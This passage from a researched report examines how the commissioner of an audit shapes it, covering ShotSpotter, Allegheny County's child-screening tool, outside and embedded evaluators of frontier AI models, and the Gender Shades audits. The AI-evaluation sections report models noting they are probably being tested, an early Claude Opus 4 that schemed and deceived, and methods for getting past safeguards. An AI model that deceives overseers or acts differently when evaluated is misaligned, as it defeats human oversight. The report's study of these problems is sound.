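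Chicago's Inspector General, a city watchdog that can investigate the police, then examined much of the same period on its own initiative. Its report, *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), covers 50,176 alerts. Investigators found evidence of a gun-related crime in 4,556 of them, or 9.1% of all alerts and 10.9% of those with a recorded outcome. The 10.9% figure almost exactly matches the MacArthur Justice Center's result.

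The Inspector General also asked how the alerts affected police behaviour. Investigators read 72 reports of street stops that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match an alert in the database. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area to help justify a stop or a search. A study of the system's accuracy would not have found this, which matters to people who live near the sensors. The office made no recommendations, and said that poor records might make it impossible to judge whether the system was worth the money. SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* pointed out that the audit concerned how police used the tool, not how well it worked.

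New York's city comptroller, who audits city agencies, examined the police department's contract with the company in 2024. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* explains how the contract measured performance:

alerts ÷ (alerts + missed shootings + shootings wrongly dismissed)

In Manhattan in January 2022, ShotSpotter sent 102 alerts, missed 18 shootings and wrongly dismissed two. Its score was 102 ÷ 122, or 84%, below the 90% target. If it had sent 100 more alerts, all false, its score would have risen to 202 ÷ 222, or 91%. The company could owe the city money for missing too many shootings, but the formula did not penalize false alarms.

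The city's auditors found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the sampled months. They chose July 2022 as one of those months because the company's contractual score was lowest then. That choice does not seem to have exaggerated the problem, because July had the highest share of confirmed alerts, at 20%.

SoundThinking (2024) replied that the audit "measures the wrong thing" and that officers often find no evidence after real gunfire. It also complained that it had no meaningful chance to comment before publication. The auditors had met company officials, but they sent two drafts to the police department, the auditee, so the department had a chance to correct errors and the vendor did not.

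| Auditor and commissioner | Question | Data | Finding | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Analytics, for the company | How many errors did customers report and the company confirm? | Company records, 2019–2021 | 97.69% accurate; 0.36% false alarms | Counts an alert as correct if nobody complains |
| MacArthur Justice Center, on its own initiative | How often did police find evidence of gun crime? | Chicago dispatch records, 2019–2021 | No evidence in 89% of deployments | Records only the first response |
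| Chicago Office of Inspector General, on its own initiative | What did police find and do after alerts? | Dispatch records and reports of street stops, 2020–2021 | Gun-crime evidence in 9.1% of alerts | No recorded outcome for 16.6% of alerts |
| New York City Comptroller, under city law | Did police oversee the contract well, and did they confirm the alerts? | Contract, invoices and police records; alerts from eight months | 8% to 20% of alerts confirmed | Months not chosen at random; later confirmations not tracked |

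The audits treat unresolved alerts in opposite ways. In June 2023, New York police confirmed 122 of 940 ShotSpotter alerts as shootings, judged 47 to be false, and could not determine whether the other 771 were gunfire. The share of correct alerts could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if none of the 771 was gunfire, to 95%, if all of them were, and the police data cannot narrow that range.

The 47 alerts make up 5% of the total, about 14 times the false-alarm rate in the company's audit. The two figures cover different places and years, but the gap suggests that customers did not report every false alarm they recognised. A controlled test could provide better evidence. Testers could fire guns and set off fireworks at recorded times and places, without telling the employees who review the sounds, then count the system's mistakes.

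Buyers also want to know whether the alerts make people safer, which none of the four audits was designed to establish. Eric Piza of Northeastern University and colleagues studied the alerts in Chicago and Kansas City with a grant from the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. They used more than 15 years of data, according to Vital City's *Learning about ShotSpotter — and Gun Violence — from Chicago*. According to the Chicago Justice Project's *What does the science say about ShotSpotter?* (2024), the alerts helped police respond faster, locate victims and recover evidence, but did not reduce gun crimes or lead to more arrests and convictions for them.

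Cities still make decisions on this incomplete evidence. In *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech*, Buchanan (2026) reported in December that Phoenix had renewed its gunshot detection contract despite limited data on whether the technology works.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Since August 2016, Allegheny County has used an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. It gives each case a score of up to 20, based largely on public records about the family. The score is meant to show how likely the authorities are to later remove a child from home. Staff must investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, whatever the score.

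Before the tool came into use, Allegheny County asked two academics, Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill, to review its ethics. Their report relied on the designers' own papers for its description of the model (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2018), and they acknowledged that their judgement depended on having understood the tool correctly. According to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, they considered it ethically appropriate, particularly because it was more accurate than the alternatives at the time. Officials agreed with the reviewers' conclusions in the department's *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019).

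The county also commissioned an evaluation of the tool in use. Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University compared screening decisions before and after the county introduced it. In 2019 they reported moderate gains in accuracy among the cases that staff chose to investigate, and small losses among the cases that staff did not. They could not fully separate the tool's effect from those of policies introduced with it.

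In 2022 a team of academics including Hao-Fei Cheng and Logan Stapleton studied how staff respond to the scores, by analysing four years of decisions and interviewing call screeners. They estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9%. Staff who are free to disagree with a biased score can therefore reduce its effect.

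The ACLU and HRDAG began by asking the county for data and documents. ACLU's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* describes how they examined the tool's design and likely effects. They found that it could lead to higher investigation rates for Black families and higher scores for households with disabled residents. They also objected to the use of past contact with public services, such as behavioural health care, because a family could not erase that history. HRDAG (2023) quotes the team's conclusion that such families are "forever seen as riskier to their children".

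ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* treats these design choices as policy decisions, such as how much one person's history should affect the score of everyone in a household. The auditors tested alternatives and found that a different design could be just as accurate. The duty to use the most accurate tool available, discussed in the earlier ethics review, therefore cannot help the county choose between two equally accurate designs that affect families differently.

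| Audit and commissioner | Question | Data | Finding | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics review, for the county | Would it be ethical to use the planned tool? | Designers' papers | Appropriate, given its accuracy | Written before the tool was in use |
| Impact evaluation, for the county | Did screening decisions improve? | County records before and after introduction | Moderate gains and small losses in accuracy | Other policies changed at the same time |
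| Cheng and colleagues, academics | How did staff change the tool's effect on racial gaps? | Four years of decisions, plus interviews | Gap of 9%, compared with 20% for the algorithm alone | The algorithm-only figure is hypothetical |
| ACLU and HRDAG, on their own initiative | How did design choices affect different families? | County data and documents | Greater burden on some groups; a similarly accurate alternative | Tests of a design do not show what staff will do with it |

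The county supplied data for this outside audit, but neither the county nor the tool's designers gave the auditors comments on their draft. Readers therefore don't have the county's response to the strongest new evidence, the alternative design. The county has also revised the tool. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lists separate methods papers for versions 1 and 2, so audits from different years may describe different models.

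### Different questions or disputed facts?

These cases offer a way to test whether outside and purchased audits disagree mainly because they ask different questions. If so, auditors who ask the same question of the same records should get similar answers, whoever commissioned them. The best example is Chicago, where a campaigning law group and a public watchdog both found no evidence of gun crime in about 89% of cases with a recorded outcome. The company's consultants had the same dispatch records as the law group. They disputed the group's interpretation of the numbers but did not accuse it of miscounting.

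Several other disagreements arose because the two sides answered different questions. The MacArthur Justice Center objected that Chicago had put its sensors in the districts with the highest proportions of Black and Latino residents. Edgeworth Analytics replied that those 12 districts also had the most homicides, and both statements can be true. In New York, public data suggested that police reached ShotSpotter alerts five minutes faster than emergency calls about many kinds of serious crime. The Comptroller's auditors compared the alerts only with calls about outdoor gunfire and found a difference of one minute and 38 seconds.

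In Allegheny County, the reviewers and the ACLU could have agreed on every number, because they asked different questions. The reviewers asked whether the county should use a tool that was more accurate than its existing methods, while the ACLU asked whether the county could have designed the tool to treat families better.

The explanation fits ShotSpotter less well. Both sides wanted to know how many alerts were for real gunfire, but neither could observe this, so each made the assumption that suited its case. The consultants counted an alert as accurate if nobody complained, while the law group counted it as unfounded if officers recorded no gun crime. Both could mislead readers this way without falsifying any numbers.

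Some disputes concern the figures themselves. ProPublica overstated how many defendants reoffended, apparently by mistake. A more recent disagreement concerns Chicago's decision to stop using ShotSpotter in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* compares the first nine months of 2024 with the same months of 2025. Police response times improved by an average of 2.36 minutes in areas that had lost their sensors, and by 1.10 minutes elsewhere. SoundThinking objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that the headline results cannot be reproduced from the project's own data. It also says the analysis ignores seasonal changes, but comparing the same months in each year largely avoids that problem.

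On balance, these disagreements come more from the choice of question and the treatment of missing evidence than from false figures. ShotSpotter's maker paid for an audit of complaints rather than a controlled test, and called the result accuracy. The law group chose the word "unfounded" for alerts that might have been real. Both audits still reflect the auditor's interests, which are easier to see in the scope and wording than in the arithmetic.

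It is also much easier to tell from the evidence whether auditors asked different questions than whether data was misreported. Outsiders could check the Chicago figures because several parties had access to the city's records. Nobody outside the company has published a comparable check of the error reports behind the 97.69% figure. If a company left complaints out of such records, its auditor might never know.

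COMPAS, ShotSpotter and the Allegheny tool are well known because people disputed them. Audits that agreed, or outside investigations that found nothing wrong, would have attracted less attention. All three systems are American and serve public agencies, which makes their records easier to obtain than those of a private employer or bank. The auditors differed in skill, access and timing as well as in who commissioned them. Three hand-picked systems therefore cannot show how often purchased audits mislead, or how much a different commissioner would have changed the result.

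## Outside evaluators of frontier AI companies

ProPublica could check COMPAS against court records, but no public record shows what an unreleased AI model can do. Only the developer has the model before release, so anyone else who wants to test it needs the developer's permission.

Frontier developers have allowed a small group of outside organisations to test their models. METR, a non-profit in California, measures how much work models can do without human help. Apollo Research, based in London, tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government and tests for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. Most of this work is narrower than an audit in the strict sense, because the evaluators measure what a model does and have no agreed standard for passing or failing it.

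### From invitation to publication

The developer chooses whom to invite and which version of the model to show them. OpenAI described its practice in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025). Some outsiders run their own tests on an early version of a model, others review the methods behind OpenAI's tests, and specialists in subjects such as biology try the model on problems from their field.

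Outside evaluators sign a confidentiality agreement before they begin. OpenAI offers them money or free use of its models, and has written that payment never depends on the result. That policy rules out the arrangement in Bolton and colleagues' model, where a rating agency is paid only if the issuer likes the rating. Evaluators may still want to please the company so that it invites them back.

METR says it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepts free model access and computing credits. In the simple model of an auditor's incentives, V then stands for continued access instead of profit. Losing access could be as serious for a group that exists to study the newest models as losing a client is for a consultancy. But METR's donors may value it partly because it is willing to criticise developers.

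Outside evaluators usually have little time. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week, down from several months for earlier models. The same month, METR wrote that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple software around the model. It said o3 could probably do better than the tests showed. METR had about four weeks with GPT-5 that summer. When the British institute and its American counterpart tested models jointly in late 2024, they warned that limited time and resources had restricted their findings.

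A rushed test tends to understate how dangerous a model is. If an evaluator fails to get a model to do something dangerous in three weeks, someone else might still manage it in six months. A short deadline therefore favours the developer, even if the developer set it for commercial reasons and did not intend to influence the result.

The developer usually sees a draft of the evaluator's report. OpenAI describes its review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR disclosed that it worked on GPT-5 under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. It said its other research did not need this approval. The requirement gave OpenAI more power than a right to correct errors would have. By comparison, pymetrics could read its auditors' findings 30 days early but could not edit them. Readers of the GPT-5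 report know that OpenAI could have blocked it, but cannot tell whether the review changed anything.

Some evaluators publish their own reports. In other cases the results appear in the developer's system card, the document a company releases with a new model, and the developer decides how much space to give them.

### What evaluators can reach

Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue for deeper access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). An evaluator with black-box access can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also covers the model's internal workings, including its weights (the numbers adjusted during training). Casper and colleagues also describe "outside-the-box" access to material such as training data, documentation and the company's internal test results.

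The tests an evaluator can run depend on the kind of access it has. With black-box access, an evaluator trying to get around a model's safeguards has to guess which wordings might work. An evaluator with access to the weights can calculate which changes to the wording make a forbidden answer more likely, or briefly retrain the model to see whether a refusal hides a dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues argued that developers could allow this without handing over a copy of the model, for example by letting evaluators work on the company's premises or through a controlled connection.

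Their paper describes a time when most outside evaluators had little more than black-box access. Developers have since widened that access. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, it could not read the model's hidden chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. By 2025 OpenAI was letting some evaluators read this text and test versions with fewer safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI also answered a list of METR's questions about how it had trained the model. METR's conclusions depended partly on those answers, which it could not check.

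The largest change came in autumn 2026, when Anthropic gave some evaluators access comparable to an employee's. This mainly fills the third gap Casper and colleagues describe, in knowledge of what the company has done and found. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, considers contact with staff the most important kind of access. He told Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

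Better access does not help much if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Apollo Research received early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before its release in February 2026. The model's outputs very often included remarks that it was probably being tested. Apollo therefore declined to give a formal assessment, since it would have needed many more experiments to learn much about the model's real behavior.

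In August 2026, researchers at the non-profit laboratory Transluce found a related problem when they kept the task the same and varied who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but Krywko reports that models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to work for AI companies. Evaluators who use employee accounts might therefore get slightly more cautious answers than the public does, although Transluce did not test this.

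### FrontierMath and a hidden commissioner

A developer can also commission the test itself. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original mathematics problems, and kept nearly all of them secret so that developers could not train models on them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems; earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark.

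OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and it could see most of the solutions. Several mathematicians who had written problems said in January 2025 that nobody had told them about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that Epoch's contract had barred it from revealing the partnership until around o3's launch. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors.

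Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and that Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the o3 score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test.

Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it solved about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, possibly with more computing power, and Epoch had since changed the set of problems, so the result does not show that OpenAI cheated.

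No evidence has emerged that OpenAI trained on the problems. The documented harm came from the contract, which kept OpenAI's role as commissioner secret. The mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to work for OpenAI, and anyone who read the 25% figure when it was announced probably did not know that the company had access to most of the answers. Disclosure a month or two later was too late to fix either problem. Epoch has since stated OpenAI's funding and access alongside the benchmark.

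### Evaluators with a desk in the building

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer continuously host outside evaluators. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. He compared them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside large banks, and immediately committed Anthropic to the plan.

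Six days later Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said the evaluators would attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic also admitted that nobody had set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, though it acknowledges that pooled or government money would be better. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore relies on the products of the company it evaluates and has reasons beyond the evaluation fee to stay on good terms with it.

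Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Anthropic has not said how much of its share will go to Accenture. Even if all of it did, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. By DeAngelo's argument, a firm of that size has far more to lose from a scandal than from one unhappy client. But Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, and its managers may depend on the contract much more than the parent company does.

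METR's arrangement followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things, and that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture uses Claude Code, which raises doubts about its operational independence. METR better meets the financial conditions, provided it keeps to its policy on payment.

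Six METR staff now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's own risk teams. Сизов (2026) describes the terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR will publish its own assessments, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how it builds its models. METR may then tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed.

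As written, these terms are a clear improvement on the GPT-5 terms, under which OpenAI had to approve the whole report. Critics still object to the redactions. Chiodo told Krywko that a company that reserves the right to withhold material has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". METR's right to comment reasonably addresses part of this concern, since an unjustified redaction would bring bad publicity. But if Anthropic removed a technical detail that a finding depended on, readers would have to take METR's word for the finding.

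Chiodo and Edwards also worry that evaluators who socialise with a company's staff may find it harder to criticise the company. Edwards calls the set-up "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Neither cites a case in which this has happened at an AI company. The supply-chain study partly supports their concern, because teams with a returning member recorded slightly fewer violations. Those auditors made short visits, while METR's staff may work beside Anthropic's for months.

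*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would probably have to step aside, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

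Amodei had already promised that embedded evaluators could publish their findings, and the October terms confirmed this for METR, but a right to publish does not give METR the authority of a bank supervisor. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, who is there by law, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after METR published something damaging, the public would at least notice. A quieter loss of cooperation, with staff taking longer to answer questions, would be much harder to see.

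The pooled funding Anthropic says it would prefer may take time. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, an industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body would depend less on any single developer but might still be reluctant to offend all of them.

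### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

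webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including around cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
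- an "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls are working;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The third layer concerns the company's controls, which the company writes itself. An auditor could truthfully report that every control worked as intended even if the controls were too weak to prevent serious harm. Large platforms have a similar advantage under the Digital Services Act when they supply the benchmarks for their own audits, but that law at least lists their duties.

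Writing in Fortune, Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticises the accord for not defining "independent". It does not settle who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. Desai also describes an arrangement that the four layers do not rule out, in which a firm helps design a company's controls, agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report on them.

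Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN also called for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). Schellman and A-LIGN both sell audits, and entry requirements would help established firms keep out cheaper rivals. The summary of Sullivan's article openly states that a credible market protects careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. This interest is a reason for caution about the remedies the firms favour, such as accreditation, but it does not affect their criticism, which anyone can check against two pages of text. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), written for readers who buy AI tools, also noted that the pact names no auditors.

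The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met members of the government's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's account of what they agreed:

| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
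| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim for an independent board committee to meet and review compliance |

A company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the controls the auditor is supposed to assess. Unless the company sets those standards early, the two sides will have to agree on a contract without knowing exactly what the auditor will check. The board committee may also meet only a month after the auditor starts, which is too soon for much of a report.

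The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) observes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date is set for finishing the audits. A company could meet every December and January deadline without an auditor having examined anything. The White House statement also uses the term "external auditor" where the accord had "independent external auditor or evaluator". This may only be shorthand, but if companies take it literally, a consultancy with close commercial ties to the developer would still count.

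The arrangements at Anthropic go further than the accord requires:

| Decision | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | External auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of evaluator | Anthropic | Anthropic | The company |
| Money | METR's stated policy is to take no payment for evaluations | Anthropic pays directly | Left to the company |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk teams | Comparable to an employee's; no agreed standard | Left to the company |
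| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic can require limited redactions | No agreed standard for reporting | Reports go to a board committee; no duty to publish |

In all three columns, the company picks its evaluator. The accord's most useful addition is the board committee, which gives the evaluator someone to report to other than the managers who run the controls. But directors owe their duties to the company and may prefer to deal with bad news privately. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a campaign group, warned two weeks before the accord that a poorly designed system could do "more to protect AI companies than people". Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that such a system might neglect the harms that affect people most.

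Having so few customers makes these weaknesses more serious. Suppose one firm audited all six signatories, and each was worth the same to it. Under the earlier assumptions about reputation, including that exposure would drive away one in five of its other clients, honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above 50% (2.5 ÷ 5). An evaluator with a large business elsewhere, or one that takes no fees, would face less pressure.

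### Government evaluators

A government institute has no fee to lose, so it could in principle report more freely. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute, which describes itself as a second check on developers and not a regulator. It does not certify any model as safe. It has generally tested unreleased models by agreement with the developers, so it depends on their goodwill much as METR does.

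That dependence may affect what the public learns. In May 2024 the institute published results for five models but identified them only by colours, such as Red and Purple. Readers could learn that some models were easy to misuse, but not which ones. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which has a legal right to its evidence, named every agency it examined. The institute may have had other reasons for using colours, and it has since published named results, including those from its joint tests with the American centre.

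Governments also have interests in the results. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek trailed American ones in performance, cost and security. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented it as proof of American dominance. The measurements may well have been right, but a government that wants its own companies to win has more reason to commission and promote that report than an equally harsh one about OpenAI or Google.

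The American centre, part of the Commerce Department, is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relies on two anonymous former officials. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

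Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought working closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. A small budget also threatens independence, because a centre that cannot build its own tests has to rely on the developers' staff and explanations, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with Boeing.

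The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August. According to The Information, in about April Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help run the centre. That same month, the centre hired a director who was gone within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Political control could explain why the centre stopped publishing, but so could the lack of a permanent leader.

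### Softer findings or fewer of them

Invited evaluators sometimes give developers unwelcome advice. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card and released a later version that it said behaved better. Later that year, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed that the risk was very low but published its disagreements with parts of the argument.

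Both examples come from a company that chose to let them appear, so they cannot show how often evaluators hold back. The clearest evidence of harm to candour concerns publication. Epoch's contract stopped it from naming its funder, OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5, and CAISSI's reports stopped coming out. None of these cases shows that a developer or an official made an evaluator change a conclusion. Embedded staff may go easy on their new colleagues, and the White House may tone down CAISSI's findings, but so far these are only predictions. Confidentiality agreements would make it hard to confirm either one if it happened.

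Anthropic's two embedded evaluators may provide better evidence. Anthropic pays Accenture, while METR has a policy of refusing the company's money, but both have desks at Anthropic and similar access. If both published assessments of the same model, readers could see whether Accenture was consistently milder. The comparison would be much weaker than the one in Gujarat, because Anthropic chose both organisations and may give them different questions. It would also require Accenture to publish its findings, which neither Accenture nor Anthropic has yet promised.

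## What happens after the audit

A frank audit helps the people affected by a system only if someone acts on its findings. The owner may fix the fault voluntarily, a regulator or court may compel a change, a legislature may pass a law, or publicity may pressure the owner into acting. One of these often leads to another, as when a newspaper story prompts a regulator to open a case.

### Routes from a finding to a change

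The simplest outcome is that the owner changes the system, as HireVue did when it changed how its software handled very short answers. If the owner is unwilling, a court can force a change. In February 2020, the Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private and family life. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* calls the ruling the first of its kind in the world. Regulators can also impose fines.

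An owner that cares only about money will change a system if

C < r × F + D

On cost alone, the owner of an audited system has reason to fix a fault if the repair costs less than the expected penalty from a regulator or court plus the business it expects to lose through bad publicity. Suppose a repair costs $400,000 and the owner sees a 10% chance of a $2 million fine. If the audit stays private, the expected cost of doing nothing is $200,000, so the owner leaves the fault alone. If publication would also cost the owner $300,000 in sales, the total rises to $500,000 and the repair becomes worthwhile. That total is still too small to make the owner scrap a product that earns $5 million.

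The commissioner's position affects which of these pressures an audit can create:

| Commissioner | Repair by the owner | Order from a regulator or court | New law | Publicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, voluntarily | Can order it directly | Only if the findings get out | Unlikely | Only if the company publishes |
| Company, under a mandate | Can order it directly | If the regulator sees the report and has the power to act | If reports show a wider problem | Where the law requires publication |
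| Agency hiring a consultancy | Can order it directly | Only if the findings get out | If the minister tells parliament | Agency decides, subject to public-records law |
| Public audit office or inspectorate | Can recommend it | Can supply evidence, but usually cannot give orders | Can report to parliament | Can publish |
| Regulator | Can negotiate it | Can use its own powers | Can advise | Can usually publish |
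| Journalists, campaigners or academics | Can ask for it | Can complain, sue or supply evidence | Can campaign or testify | Can publish |

A commissioner with direct control over a system can still decide not to act on the audit's findings. A legal duty to respond doesn't guarantee that the recommendations will be followed either. X responded to its first audit under the Digital Services Act by refusing the recommendations on systemic risk.

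### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The best-measured case of companies changing their products after an audit involves software that classifies faces in photographs as male or female. In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, on photographs of members of parliament chosen to balance men and women and lighter and darker skin. According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, each product misclassified between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's and IBM's products misclassified 0.3% or less of lighter-skinned men.

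The auditors sent the paper to the three companies on 19 December 2017, with the company names removed, and published it with the names in February 2018. All three released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the percentage-point difference between the highest and lowest error rates among four groups: lighter-skinned men, lighter-skinned women, darker-skinned men and darker-skinned women.

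| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |

Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini suggest that naming several competitors at once helped, because no company would want to be the only one that had not improved.

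Actionable Auditing compared only five companies, and the ones named in Gender Shades were not chosen at random. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, had no 2017 results, so they may also have been improving, from a worse starting point. The named companies might already have been working on new versions, which seems especially possible for IBM, given how quickly it released one. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own audit. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, which is direct evidence that it influenced them.

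IBM's own test of its new version gave an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. A repair can therefore look much better when the company that made it chooses how to measure it.

*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai in October 2019 on photographs of 80 celebrities. No earlier study had publicly audited Clarifai. When the software guessed gender, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 0.25 points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon had by then been through its own public audit and released a new version. Amazon's results from 2018 and 2019 are not directly comparable because the photographs were different, but the pattern fits the idea that companies respond to being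 named.

Microsoft and Amazon, which had both been through a public audit of gender classification, had much larger gaps when their software guessed people's ages, at 29.5 and 29.1 points. Clarifai's age gap, at 11.2 points, was smaller than its gender gap. Companies may therefore fix only the task that an auditor has publicised. But nobody had published an earlier measurement of the age gaps, so they may have shrunk too. *Saving Face* also questions whether better gender classification is a worthwhile remedy, since the technology can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it works as designed.

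Some later changes went beyond improving accuracy. In June 2020, IBM left the facial-recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling the technology to American police, at least for a time. The announcements came during nationwide protests over racial equality, so the audits were at most one cause among several.

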